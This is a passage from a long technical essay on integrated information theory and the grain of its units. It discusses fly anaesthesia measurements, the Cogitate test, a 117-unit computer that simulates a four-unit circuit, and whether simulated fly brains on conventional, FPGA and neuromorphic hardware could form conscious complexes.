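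They defined the timescale in two ways. One method compared the state at one moment with the state some milliseconds later. The other averaged the voltage over periods of that length and compared successive periods. Both methods worked on simulated signals that affected each other after a delay of ten steps. Φ peaked at ten steps, even when the researchers varied the delay slightly or hid one of three interacting signals from the analysis.

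Φ showed no such peak in the flies. As the timescale lengthened, it tended to fall with the first method and rise with the second, whether the flies were awake or anaesthetized. Leung and Tsuchiya then found that the ratio of waking to anaesthetized Φ peaked at about 5 milliseconds with the first method but had no intermediate peak with the second. The first method's peak is shallow, since the logarithm of the ratio on their fitted curve rises from 0.433 at one millisecond to only 0.487 at the peak. IIT selects the grain with the most integrated information, so even a sharp peak in the ratio, which shows where waking and anaesthesia differ most, would not identify the flies' units.

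Measures of this kind are better at tracking changes in arousal than at finding a grain. Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*, had found less integrated information under anaesthesia in the same fly recordings. Results from people are less clear. *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography* (2018) averaged estimates of Φ over many small sets of scalp electrodes in volunteers given different anaesthetics. The estimates fell consistently in both experiments only in the alpha frequency band. The study acknowledges that the right grain for measuring Φ is unclear.

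A simulation can at least start with neurons as its units. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* (Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski, 2026) describes a network of three simplified neurons set up to behave like OR, AND and XOR gates. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of its voltage at every step and fires when the voltage meets its firing condition. When no voltage carried over between steps, the network reproduced the published Φ values for those gates, from 0.25 to 1.917 depending on the state.

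The researchers then varied the connection strengths from 0 to 100 millivolts and the time constant, which controls how slowly voltage leaks away, from one to eight steps. Φ was zero when connections were very weak or at their strongest, and mostly above zero between 37.5 and 87.5 millivolts. Average Φ tended to grow with the time constant, especially for the stronger connections in that range. The apparent complexity of the firing did not predict Φ. Adding random spikes to one neuron could raise Φ by as much as 420% or lower it, depending on the settings. When the source of those spikes was counted as a fourth unit, Φ was always zero because nothing in the network affected the source.

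Danilczuk and colleagues did not search for the best grain. They counted each neuron as on when it fired and off otherwise, because the alternatives had too many states. Dividing each voltage into 100 bands would give three neurons a million joint states. But the two-state description leaves out voltage differences that can affect whether a neuron fires next. With a connection strength of 62.5 millivolts and a time constant of four steps, one incoming spike raises the AND neuron from rest to 62.5 millivolts, below its 100-millivolt threshold, so it stays off. A quarter of that voltage leaks away, and a second single spike at the next step brings it to 109.4 millivolts, so the neuron fires. A neuron at rest would stay off after the same spike, even though both were off beforehand.

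More realistic neuron models make this problem worse. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the standard description of how ion channels generate spikes, each neuron has one variable for its voltage, three for its channels and at least one for its synapses. Even if each variable has only two values, three such neurons have at least 2¹⁵, or 32,768, joint states. Danilczuk and colleagues show that a network of model neurons can have integrated information, but they assume that the neurons are its units.

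### Predictions about grain

IIT nevertheless makes predictions that depend on grain. The main one, from Marshall and colleagues, is that a change in the timing or rate of spikes alters experience only if it switches some unit's macro state.

Suppose neurons were the units, with an update of 30 milliseconds, and a neuron counted as on if it had fired at least twice in the last 30 milliseconds. A neuron that fires steadily 100 times a second produces three spikes in each window, and at 200 times a second it produces six. It is on throughout in both cases, so neither doubling its rate nor moving each spike by a millisecond or two should change the experience. This is a bold prediction, because neuroscientists often link how intense a stimulus seems to how fast neurons fire. IIT's proponents could reply that a more intense stimulus also switches on more neurons.

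Timing matters more when a neuron fires close to its threshold, because the 30-millisecond window slides forward one step at a time. Two spikes at 5 and 20 milliseconds would keep this neuron on for 15 steps, while spikes at 10 and 12 milliseconds would keep it on for 28. The same number of spikes can produce different sequences of macro states, so a clean experiment would use steady firing.

The experiment would still be hard to interpret. Doubling a neuron's firing rate affects the cells it connects to, some of which may soon switch state, and under IIT the experience can then change. People also report their experiences by means of those later effects, so a changed report need not mean that the original change in rate altered the experience. The choice of mapping is a bigger problem. If doubling the rate did change what people saw, a defender of IIT could say that "on" begins at four spikes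 instead of two. The experiment can refute the prediction only if someone fixes the mapping beforehand. Under IIT, that requires calculating φ_s, which nobody can yet do for a neuron.

IIT's proponents have sketched a way to approach the calculation. Experimenters would use light to make chosen neurons fire, record how other neurons respond, and estimate how much those responses depend on each connection. They would repeat the analysis with groups of neurons as the units and with longer time intervals, to find the units and interval that give the network the most power over itself. Finally, they would test whether the firing of one neuron can change an experience or only the average activity of its minicolumn can. If the calculation identified minicolumns as the units but single neurons could change an experience, that would count against the theory. So would a calculated interval of a microsecond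 or a minute, since IIT's proponents hold that a moment of experience lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

The most prominent experimental test of IIT, by the Cogitate consortium, did not address any of this. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared IIT with the theory that a content becomes conscious when a network involving the prefrontal cortex amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. Proponents of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging in 120 of them, magnetoencephalography in 102 and electrodes inside the skull in 34.

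| Question | IIT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | Largely as predicted |
| Does the activity last as long as the image? | Yes, at the back of the cortex | Partly: 25 of 657 electrodes there tracked the duration, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second |
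| Do visual areas at the back of the cortex stay synchronized? | Yes, throughout the experience | No: the synchrony was brief |

The rival theory also had trouble. It predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the consortium declined to judge between the theories.

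Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested its proposed location in the brain. Their signals pool the activity of many neurons, and they showed even the briefest image for more than sixteen updates of 30 milliseconds, so the results would look the same whether the units were synapses, neurons or minicolumns. The missing synchrony counts against what IIT's proponents expected of the back of the cortex, whatever the grain of its units.

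*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. A test of grain would need control over individual neurons, which researchers can manipulate far more freely in animals than in people. It would also need some way of telling what the animal experiences.

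## A computer that simulates a four-unit circuit

Nobody can yet write out the transition probability matrix (TPM) of a neuron, but a computer's TPM follows from how its gates are designed to respond to each input. Researchers can therefore calculate exact values under integrated information theory (IIT) for a small enough machine. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared a circuit of four on-off units with a computer that simulates it. The two go through the same states in the same order. Findlay and colleagues asked whether they also have the same cause-effect structure, because under IIT two systems with different structures have different experiences.

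In an earlier, simpler example, Albantakis and colleagues compared three deterministic systems of three units each, which all gave the same outputs for the same inputs. The first formed a single complex with a Φ of 21.01, and the other two had different structures. Each of those systems was wired for one job. Findlay and colleagues instead used a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, as ordinary computers do, so its wiring stays the same whatever it simulates.

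### One update of the circuit, eight updates of the machine

The target circuit has four units, P, Q, R and S. It is deterministic and runs by itself from a starting state. It has only 16 possible states, so it must begin to repeat within 16 steps.

The computer has 117 units. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues describe its parts in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, an essay that summarizes the experiment.

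| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′ | Hold the present state of the simulated circuit |
| Program and instruction registers | Hold the circuit's TPM |
| Multiplexer | Uses the present state to look up the next one in the TPM |
| Buffers | Keep the next state until the data registers can take it |
| Clock and frequency dividers | Determine when the data registers change |

Suppose P and R are on, and in the circuit's next state only Q is on. In the computer, P′ and R′ are on, and the program registers contain the whole table of next states. For a deterministic circuit of four units, this table needs only 64 bits, four for each of the 16 present states.

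A multiplexer is a switch that passes on one of many inputs, selected by an address. Here the address is the simulated state. We can picture the lookup as repeated halving, in which the state of P′ narrows the 16 candidate rows to eight, Q′ to four, R′ to two and S′ to one. That row contains "off, on, off, off", which goes to the buffers.

The data registers keep their old values until the clock lets in the buffers' contents. If P′ changed while the multiplexer was still working out the other new values, the machine would look those up from a mixture of old and new states. Once the buffers' contents are let in, P′ and R′ turn off, Q′ turns on, and the lookup starts again. The whole cycle takes eight updates, and the registers hold the same simulated state throughout.

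Read every eighth update, the registers therefore go through the same sequence of states as the circuit for as long as both systems run. Findlay and colleagues call this functional equivalence. Simulating a different four-unit circuit requires changing the contents of the program registers but not the wiring.

### One complex against 24

All four units of PQRS form a single complex. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, gives the complex's Φ as 391.25 intrinsic bits (ibits), IIT's unit of integrated information. The paper warns against reading ibits as the bits of ordinary information theory, which measure how much an outside observer's uncertainty falls. The value is high for four units, which can form at most 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations.

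The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero. It splits into 24 small complexes, each with few distinctions and relations and a Φ of at most 6. Their Φ values would total at most 144, well short of 391, and IIT doesn't allow adding them anyway, because each complex is a separate entity. *From cacophony to hierarchy* loosely gives the computer itself a Φ below 6, but the computer has no Φ of its own, and that figure applies to its complexes.

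If the clock runs by itself, that explains why φ_s is zero for the whole machine. The clock drives the registers, but nothing in the machine drives the clock, so cutting its inputs from the other parts changes nothing. One such cut is enough to make φ_s zero. The same holds for program registers that nothing rewrites. The result therefore does not depend on small numbers or on a close comparison between cuts.

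Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had expected a result like the 24 fragments. In *Consciousness* (2014), they suspected that a computer simulating a brain would break down into many tiny complexes, because each part of a digital circuit connects to few others. They also thought these complexes would exist at the very fast timescale of the computer's clock.

Findlay and colleagues then replaced the target circuit with WXYZ, which follows Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. A cell that is off turns on only if its right-hand neighbour is on, and a cell that is on turns off only if both neighbours are on. An unlimited row of such cells can carry out any computation, although four cells cannot.

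WXYZ has a substantially different cause-effect structure from PQRS. With the new table in its program registers, the computer has much the same collection of small, simple structures as before. Marshall and colleagues call this a double dissociation because PQRS and the computer have the same function but different structures, while the computer's function changes with its program and its structures stay nearly the same.

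It is less clear how similar the computer's structures remain when it simulates a different system. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which applies IIT to free will, says they would be the same whatever system the computer simulated. Marshall and colleagues say only that they remain qualitatively similar. The weaker claim is safer because IIT scores a system in a particular state, and changing the program changes the state of the program registers. Parts that read those registers then have different background conditions, so their scores could shift a little.

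Given IIT's rules, the experiment shows that a system's cause-effect structure cannot be determined from its sequence of states. Concluding that the two systems also differ in experience requires IIT's claim that experience is identical to cause-effect structure, which a computational functionalist would reject.

### Trying to recover the circuit at a coarser grain

So far, the analysis has treated each of the 117 units and each update separately. But the registers repeat the circuit's states every eighth update, so at a coarser grain, four macro units, one for each simulated unit, might have the same TPM as PQRS. Under IIT, their φ_s and Φ would then have to equal those of PQRS.

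Marshall and colleagues report in their essay that no coarser grain reproduces the circuit's structure, because the computer's intrinsic units do not match the functions that matter for the simulation and bottlenecks in the machine prevent any complex from having a high Φ. They refer to *Intrinsic units* for the details, but the worked examples in that paper are invented circuits of two, four and eight units. The steps and numbers that follow are therefore inferred from that paper's rules and the computer's layout, not taken from a derivation by Marshall and colleagues.

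IIT does not let two macro units of one complex share a micro unit, which causes a problem for the obvious macro unit for P. That unit would consist of the register P′ and the parts of the processor that work out P's next state. Each of its updates would span eight micro updates, and it would be on whenever P′ is on at the end of them. But the machine's one multiplexer and one clock serve all four registers, so macro units built this way for the other three registers would include them too.

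A computer this small almost has to share components among the units it simulates. If every entry of the table took one unit, the program would take 64. A separate tree of two-way switches for each of the four results would take 15 units per tree, or 60 in all, bringing the total to 124, more than the whole computer has. If we assign the shared multiplexer to P, it no longer works for the others, because the procedure for building a macro table replaces the inputs of P's constituents with noise when it calculates Q's next state. Q′ then loads a random result unrelated to the state of the circuit.

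A larger computer could give every simulated unit its own processor. The simplest target for testing whether that would help, while still being one system, is a pair of units that copy each other's state at every update. By the 2023 formulas, the pair has a φ_s of 2. Its simulator needs only two registers, P′ and Q′, a buffer for each, and a clock signal, the only shared part, that comes on for one update in eight. P's buffer copies Q′, and Q's buffer copies P′. Each register keeps its state while the clock signal is off and takes its buffer's state when the signal is on.

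The same formulas give these values of φ_s for groups of the simulator's parts.

| Clock signal | One register alone | A register and its buffer | Both registers and both buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off now and one update ago (six updates in eight) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On one update ago | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A register and its buffer cannot form a macro unit because the register sends nothing to its own buffer. The pair usually fails the second requirement too, since the register alone is more irreducible than the pair. A register has to hold its state reliably, which gives it a strong effect on itself, and its links to the rest of the processor add nothing to that effect.

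The last column shows how the clock affects the whole loop. Signals can travel from P′ through Q's buffer to Q′, and back through P's buffer to P′, but only while the clock signal is on. φ_s is the smaller of a cause value and an effect value. The effect value is above zero only if the clock signal is on now, and the cause value only if it was on one update ago. A pulse that lasts one update never meets both conditions, so the loop's φ_s is always zero, even though the simulation depends on the loop. The same is true of a target unit that depends on its own previous state, because its loop through the processor passes through the same gate.

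### A loophole for simple targets

One other choice gets further. The macro unit for P can be the register P′ alone, over eight updates, with the buffers left in the background. Background units may carry a macro unit's influence, as long as each does so for only one macro unit. Q's buffer can then carry the influence of P′, and P's buffer can carry that of Q′.

Starting just before the clock signal comes on, P's buffer copies Q′ during the first update. The signal then lets the buffer's content into P′, which keeps it for the rest of the eight updates. The same happens in the other direction. The two registers therefore copy each other at the macro grain exactly as the target's units do, and their φ_s is 2, the same as the target's. The clock can belong to either register's share of the background because it needs no input from the registers.

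This system scores zero at the other seven moments of the cycle. When the procedure calculates P's next state, it replaces the inputs of Q′ with noise so that Q′ cannot pass on the influence of other units. This also stops Q′ from holding its own state, which lasts for one update in the calculation instead of the eight it lasts in the real register. Unless the clock signal comes on right after that update, P's buffer picks up noise before P′ can load the state. If the signal is already on, P′ instead loads what the buffer held at the start, which does not depend on the present state of Q′.

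On a literal reading of the rules, the simulator of this simple target has the target's integrated information for one update in eight. Findlay and colleagues conclude that the dissociation does not depend on what the simulated system does. The loophole doesn't refute this conclusion, because this small simulator is hard-wired and has no stored program. But it shows that the failure at coarser grains comes from particular features of a machine, and that registers and a clock alone are not enough to cause it.

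The way the machine combines signals matters most. Suppose P should turn on only when Q and R are both on. Some gate in the processor must then read both Q′ and R′, and it can go in three places.

If the gate stays in the background, it can work for only one macro unit. If that unit is Q, the procedure replaces the gate's input from R′ with noise. The gate then comes on half the time when Q is on and never when Q is off, so P no longer depends on R. If P is meant to come on when exactly one of Q and R is on, it ends up depending on neither, because comparing Q with noise gives only noise. Marshall and colleagues intend this result in *Intrinsic units*, where the units of a complex, not the background, have to do the combining.

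If the gate goes into the same macro unit as P′, the gate keeps all its inputs. But the group then has to pass the test for a unit, and it scores zero for the reasons in the table.

The gate can also count as a unit. The system would then contain units that the target lacks, so its structure would differ from the target's even if it scored well. It probably would not score well, because the present address in a multiplexer makes most of the gates irrelevant. When P′ rules out eight rows, the switches that handle those rows keep working, but their outputs do not affect the next switch. Cutting off one of these outputs changes nothing, so any system that includes such a switch has a φ_s of zero at the micro grain. Without these switches, only a narrow path from the registers to the buffers remains, and this is presumably the sort of bottleneck that Marshall and colleagues have in mind.

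This last option is the hardest to exclude by reasoning alone. One could mix registers over eight updates with gates over one or two, choose which gates to leave out, and try many mappings. Some of these mixed systems might have some integrated information at some moments of the cycle. Whenever PQRS's units combine their inputs, the rules exclude any copy of PQRS made of four macro units, not just the obvious grouping. But the rules do not by themselves determine how much integrated information the best coarse system in the computer has.

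### How far the result extends

An exhaustive search could not have found that number. The 117 units have about 10^35 subsets, and a single macro unit built directly from four of them over eight updates has 2^32 possible sequences of states, so the number of its possible mappings has more than a billion digits. Marshall and colleagues say that the bottlenecks made the analysis feasible because they allow shortcuts. This supports the result at the micro grain, where one cut that makes no difference is enough to rule out a set of units. It also means that the method suits machines with bottlenecks. Marshall and colleagues plan to study neuromorphic computers, which imitate the layout of nervous systems, and expect those calculations to be much harder because such machines lack the bottlenecks.

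The experiment covers one architecture and two programs, each for a circuit with 16 states. The claim about larger machines rests on an argument rather than a test. Marshall and colleagues say that the same design can grow to any size and simulate any target while keeping the features that fragment it. This is convincing for the machine as a whole, because adding memory or a wider multiplexer does not give the clock an input, so φ_s stays at zero. It is less convincing for the fragments, because a larger machine with faster arithmetic or several processors that exchange signals might have a fragment with a Φ above 6. Ruling that out would require examining the loops in that machine. Findlay and colleagues say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons of a brain without replicating the experience.

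The computer is also a model, and its 117 units are stipulated to be the finest there are, so each qualifies as a unit without a test. Real chips need a separate analysis because their transistors have parts, and whether a gate or a register is a unit is the same sort of question as whether a neuron is one.

Unlike these limits, the revision of φ_s by Mayner and colleagues removes the contrast between 391 and 6. The revised formula gives every deterministic system a score of zero, so neither the circuit nor any part of the computer has integrated information. PQRS is therefore no longer a complex. The essay adopts the revised requirement but still reports the old values, and it proposes building some indeterminism into both systems in future work.

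A little noise would restore part of the contrast. If each unit of PQRS erred 5% of the time, the circuit's most likely next state would have a probability of 0.95⁴, or 0.815, and its φ_s would be at most 0.296. A single register with the same error rate would have a φ_s of 0.074. The circuit's φ_s could therefore be up to four times the register's, but its Φ would need a new calculation.

Noise makes the simulation harder. If each of the computer's 117 units erred 5% of the time, the computer would have about a 0.25% chance of completing one update without a mistake, and it needs eight updates to simulate one update of the circuit. To simulate a noisy circuit, a computer needs either reliable parts and a separate source of randomness, or noise tuned so that its registers err as often as the circuit does. With reliable parts, the revised formula gives a low φ_s whatever the architecture.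 For example, a register that fails once in a billion updates has a φ_s of about a billionth.

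## Simulated neurons on conventional and neuromorphic hardware

The 117-unit computer simulates a four-unit circuit. Researchers already simulate the whole brain of a fruit fly on machines with well-documented layouts, so one can follow a single simulated neuron through real hardware and look for parts that could count as that neuron.

### A fly brain as a list of numbers

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the 127,400 neurons in a wiring map of an adult fly's brain. Each model neuron has a voltage, v, and an input, g, which change according to two equations:

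dv/dt = (g − (v + 52 mV)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Without incoming spikes, a neuron's input fades and its voltage settles at −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, and the voltage drops back to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike raises or lowers the input of each target neuron by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two neurons.

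The model leaves out the shapes of cells, the direct electrical links between some of them, long-range chemical signals and all spontaneous firing. Even so, 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test agreed with experiments on flies. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron for feeding in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron became active in only one run out of 100.

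Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly brain that controls a simulated body, which the company calls a work in progress. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model is based on the one by Shiu and colleagues, and that the company hopes to simulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years and eventually a human brain.

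Shiu and colleagues ran their model on ordinary processors with Brian2, a program for simulating spiking neurons. The program keeps all the voltages in one list and all the inputs in another, and each neuron is a position in both lists. For each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, the processor copies part of the lists from memory, does the arithmetic, writes the results back and moves on to the next part. Once it has updated every neuron, it finds those that have spiked and, after a delay, adds their effects to the entries of their targets.

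One simulated second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread. Each step therefore takes about 30 milliseconds, or less than a quarter of a microsecond per neuron. For the rest of the step, each neuron is a few numbers in memory while the circuits that updated it update other neurons.

### Looking for the parts that make up one neuron

The numbers that describe a simulated neuron are not tied to fixed parts of the hardware. *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) gives several reasons. The operating system gives a program whatever memory is free, so the same neuron's voltage can be stored in different memory cells from one run to the next. Numbers that are next to each other in the program's list may be far apart on the chip. A different processor core may do the arithmetic each time, and the core may not be chosen until the work needs doing.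 Nothing in the memory cells marks their contents as a voltage, since the same cells could hold text, so one can find the voltage only by working out how the program uses the cells.

Shiller compares a brain to an army and a computer to a corporation. An observer can learn a lot about an army's state from satellite pictures, but a corporation's state depends on contracts, debts and paperwork scattered over many places.

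Some of this looseness comes from general-purpose computers, not from simulation itself. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) describes a simulation of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. Each neuron has its own 24 bits of memory at a fixed place on the chip. The simulation runs slightly faster than real time, taking about 87 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity.

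The neurons still share arithmetic circuits, with each of the chip's 42 lanes serving about 3,970 neurons in turn. A neuron's connections are stored in a table on separate memory chips. When the neuron spikes, the machine puts a 64-bit record in a queue, and this record alone represents the spike as it travels along the axon. Eighteen steps later, the machine reads the record, looks up the neuron's connections and adds each weight to its target.

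Even the meaning of the 24 bits changes. Normally 11 of them hold the input and 13 hold the voltage, but while a neuron recovers from a spike, those 13 bits count the remaining steps, using numbers that the voltage can never reach.

Under integrated information theory (IIT), a simulated neuron's 24 bits can't form one macro unit. Each memory cell keeps its own state through a small feedback loop, and no bit affects another until a lane reads and rewrites them. Cutting the bits apart therefore changes nothing, so their joint φ_s is zero.

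Adding the lane would connect the bits, since it reads all of them and writes back the result. But the lane does the same for thousands of other neurons, and macro units can't share micro units, so it can't be part of every neuron's unit. The same rule applies to the multiplexer of the 117-unit computer.

A real neuron, by contrast, has a definite set of parts to test. Its membrane and channels stay with it, and they produce its next state without taking turns with the channels of other cells. Whether these parts pass the test for a unit is an open question.

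Timing is a separate problem, because a macro unit's update lasts a fixed number of micro updates, while Ye's steps take longer when there are more spikes to deliver. The steps average about 6,950 clock cycles, but for one test image about 8% took more than 8,000. A macro unit that updated every 6,950 cycles would soon no longer line up with the simulated steps. An engineer could fix this by adding waiting time so that every step lasts equally long, but giving each neuron its own arithmetic hardware would require a different machine.

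Shiller's concern comes from functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on a system's organization and not on its material, so it does not depend on IIT. He asks what it takes for a machine to have an organization at all. One of his worries is that numbers in memory are passive. Neurons act directly on each other, whereas a stored activation does nothing until a processor reads it.

Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen brain and builds a new one out of fresh atoms, frozen in the state the first would have reached next. Feeding each output back in produces the sequence of states a living brain would go through. His intuition is that this series of frozen brains would not be conscious. He thinks a neural network in memory works similarly, since the program reads old activations and writes new ones elsewhere.

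A functionalist has some room to disagree about this example, because the machine is an active part of the system. Shiller finds the case for each of his requirements somewhat weak. He claims only that together they make it plausible that present computers lack the right organization, which is a weaker conclusion than IIT's.

### How firmly IIT's proponents have ruled out simulated brains

The journal version of *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) gives two separate arguments about a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. One is that the brain is real and the simulated brain is virtual. Tononi and Koch argue that a simulation of a conscious brain is not conscious, just as a simulation of a giant star does not bend spacetime around the computer. The comparison illustrates their view more than it supports it, because it assumes that consciousness resembles mass and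 not computation.

The other argument is about the computer, which is as real as the brain. Tononi and Koch say one must analyse its physical components, such as transistors, and find the grain at which integrated information is highest. They write only that they "suspect" the computer would "likely" break down into small complexes. They also allow in a note that a neuromorphic model of the brain, built directly in hardware, might one day approach human consciousness.

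Koch later dropped this caution in an interview, Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Become Conscious?*, saying that a conventional computer's integrated information is "minute" whether it is running a weather simulation, playing poker or simulating a brain in full biological detail. He again attributed this to the small number of connections per transistor.

That reason is weak on its own because it applies to the finest grain. A molecule in a neuron also interacts directly with few others, yet a neuron can have thousands of inputs. If grouping molecules into cells can overcome the limit, the argument must also show that grouping transistors can't. The rules about shared parts exclude copies of the simulated neurons, but they don't exclude every other grouping that might score well.

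The calculation for the 117-unit computer was the first detailed support for the claim. In their essay on artificial consciousness, Marshall and colleagues conclude from it that standard digital architectures do not give rise to consciousness, however sophisticated their functions. They limit this conclusion to von Neumann machines, which have a central processor and a separate memory that holds both program and data. According to their theory, no machine is conscious because of the function it performs, but they say that whether some machine might be conscious because of its physical make-up still needs to be studied.

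The proponents' confidence about conventional computers has grown faster than the evidence, which still consists of one small model and an argument that larger machines share its bottlenecks. They remain as open to the possibility that other hardware could be conscious as they were in 2015.

### Chips with a place for every neuron

Neuromorphic chips keep memory close to the circuits that use it, and their artificial neurons communicate through spikes. On most of these chips, an artificial neuron is not a physical thing, although people often speak as if it were.

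Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran the model by Shiu and colleagues on Loihi 2, a digital neuromorphic chip made by Intel. They needed 12 chips with 120 cores each, so each of the 1,440 cores simulates on average about 97 of the model's roughly 140,000 neurons. A core keeps its neurons' states in its own memory and updates them one after another by running a short program.

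The synapses are even less like separate objects. Up to 10,356 neurons in the model send input to a single target, more connections than one core's memory could hold. Many of these connections have the same strength, so Wang and colleagues let all the neurons that affect a target equally share one stored entry, which reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron to 165. Thousands of connections that are physically distinct in the fly are therefore represented by a small set of shared numbers on the chip.

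Wang and colleagues also compare the main designs. SpiNNaker, developed for simulating brains, consists of many small ARM processors, the type found in phones, connected by a network designed to carry spikes. IBM's TrueNorth, like Loihi, has specialized digital circuits. It fits a million neurons on a chip but allows each only 256 inputs. BrainScaleS uses analog circuits, in which a varying voltage represents the neuron's membrane voltage without having to be calculated.

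| Hardware | Where a neuron's state is | What updates it | Does each neuron have its own circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU or GPU | General memory, at a place that can change | Arithmetic circuits that serve any program | No |
| Ye's FPGA | 24 bits at a fixed place | A lane that serves about 3,970 neurons | Only for memory |
| SpiNNaker | Memory that one small processor uses | A program on that processor, one neuron at a time | Only for memory |
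| Loihi 2 | Memory inside one core | A program on that core, about 97 neurons in turn | Only for memory |
| BrainScaleS | A voltage in an analog circuit | The same circuit, continuously | Yes |

A GPU has thousands of arithmetic circuits, so it updates many neurons at once, but none of those circuits belongs to a particular neuron. Loihi and SpiNNaker prevent the movement of simulated neurons between circuits that troubles Shiller, who gives Loihi as an example of how to keep a neural network's parts in place. Neurons still share circuits on these chips, though on a smaller scale, and IIT's rules don't allow a circuit that serves 97 neurons to be part of 97 units.

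But IIT doesn't require the units of such a machine to match its simulated neurons. A whole core could be a candidate unit, since it has its own memory and arithmetic circuits, which it doesn't share with other cores. Cores also send spikes to one another in both directions, so a system of cores has loops. Nobody has calculated the integrated information of a system of cores, so what IIT implies about a large digital machine is less settled than Koch's remark suggests.

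Even if it scored well, the resulting complex would have little to do with a fly. Wang and colleagues assigned neurons to cores in list order, moving to the next core when one reached capacity, so what a core contains depends on list order and memory limits. They also tried a second way of storing connections, which needed 2,400 cores on 20 chips and a limit of 4,096 inputs per neuron. A complex of cores would have at most 1,440 units with the first method and 2,400 with the second, though the simulated fly would be almost the same. If IIT is right, the machine's experience could depend more on how engineers allocate memory than on which animal it simulates.

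### Testing an artificial neuron

An analog neuron passes the easiest part of the test because it has its own parts, and it also has a loop. In a typical integrate-and-fire circuit, charge collects on a capacitor until the voltage is high enough for a comparator to produce a spike, which resets the capacitor. The reset sends a signal from the circuit's output back to its beginning, as the returning spike does in a real neuron.

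A simplified version of the circuit shows when that loop is enough. It has two on-off parts, a membrane (the capacitor) and a comparator, both currently off. The comparator has a 0.95 probability of being on at the next update if the membrane is on now, and 0.05 if the membrane is off. If the comparator is on, the reset gives the membrane a 0.05 probability of being on next. If the comparator is off, that probability is 0.95 for a membrane that is already on. For a membrane that is off, it is 0.05 with no incoming current and 0.6 with a steady current. These probabilities are invented, and the φ_s values below are calculated from them for single updates.

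| Incoming current | Membrane alone, 2023 formulas | Membrane alone, 2026 formulas | Both parts, either version | Can the circuit be a unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0 | No |
| Steady | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.334 | Yes |

The comparator alone always scores zero, like the hillock in the invented two-part cell. Without a current, the membrane is likely to stay off whether or not the comparator resets it, so cutting the reset connection makes no difference and the circuit scores zero. With a current, the membrane would probably charge up unless a spike prevented it, so the connection matters. The artificial neuron would therefore be a unit while other neurons were driving it and would split into smaller units when they stopped.

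A real circuit has many more parts than two. To show that it counts as a unit, an experimenter would have to

- measure the transition probability matrix (TPM) of its smallest parts;
- show that those parts together score higher than any smaller system within the circuit;
- check that no part also belongs to another neuron; and
- show that the network scores higher with whole circuits as its units than with transistors, groups of circuits or anything else.

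The third condition is a problem even for BrainScaleS. Its neurons have their own analog circuits, but their spikes travel as digital messages on shared lines, whereas a biological axon carries spikes from only one cell. The shared lines are go-betweens, and IIT allows a go-between to mediate for only one macro unit. To meet IIT's rules in full, a chip might need separate wires as well as separate circuits for its neurons, but sharing wires is one of the main ways engineers fit large networks on a chip.

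The result would also matter for the idea of replacing a brain's neurons one by one with artificial ones. Under IIT, an artificial neuron that was not a unit could change the complex even if it produced the same spikes as the neuron it replaced.

### The neuromorphic proposal

Marshall and colleagues propose starting this work with a model of a neuromorphic computer. They would program it to reproduce the behaviour of a simple target system, as the 117-unit computer does, then look for complexes at all grains and compare the structures. They name BrainScaleS as a practical platform for such simulations.

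They expect the TPM to be the easier part, since one can derive it from an artificial system's design. That is true of digital chips, but analog circuits are harder because their voltages vary continuously, while IIT needs a finite list of on-off micro units, and because no two copies of an analog circuit behave exactly alike. Analog hardware, which most resembles neurons, therefore presents some of the same difficulties as measuring real neurons.

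They think the harder part is calculating φ_s without the bottlenecks that allowed shortcuts before. They suggest two approaches. One is to examine only the states most likely to give a high φ_s and use the network's layout to pick out promising cuts. The other is to sample states and cuts at random and estimate φ_s, with a confidence interval or a test of whether it is zero. They would check both approaches on networks small enough to calculate φ_s exactly, and use the errors to judge the estimates for larger networks.

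Randomly sampling cuts could easily make a system look integrated when it isn't, because the sample could miss the one cut that loses nothing. The network's wiring diagram would help, because it makes it easy to find a part that receives no signals from the rest.

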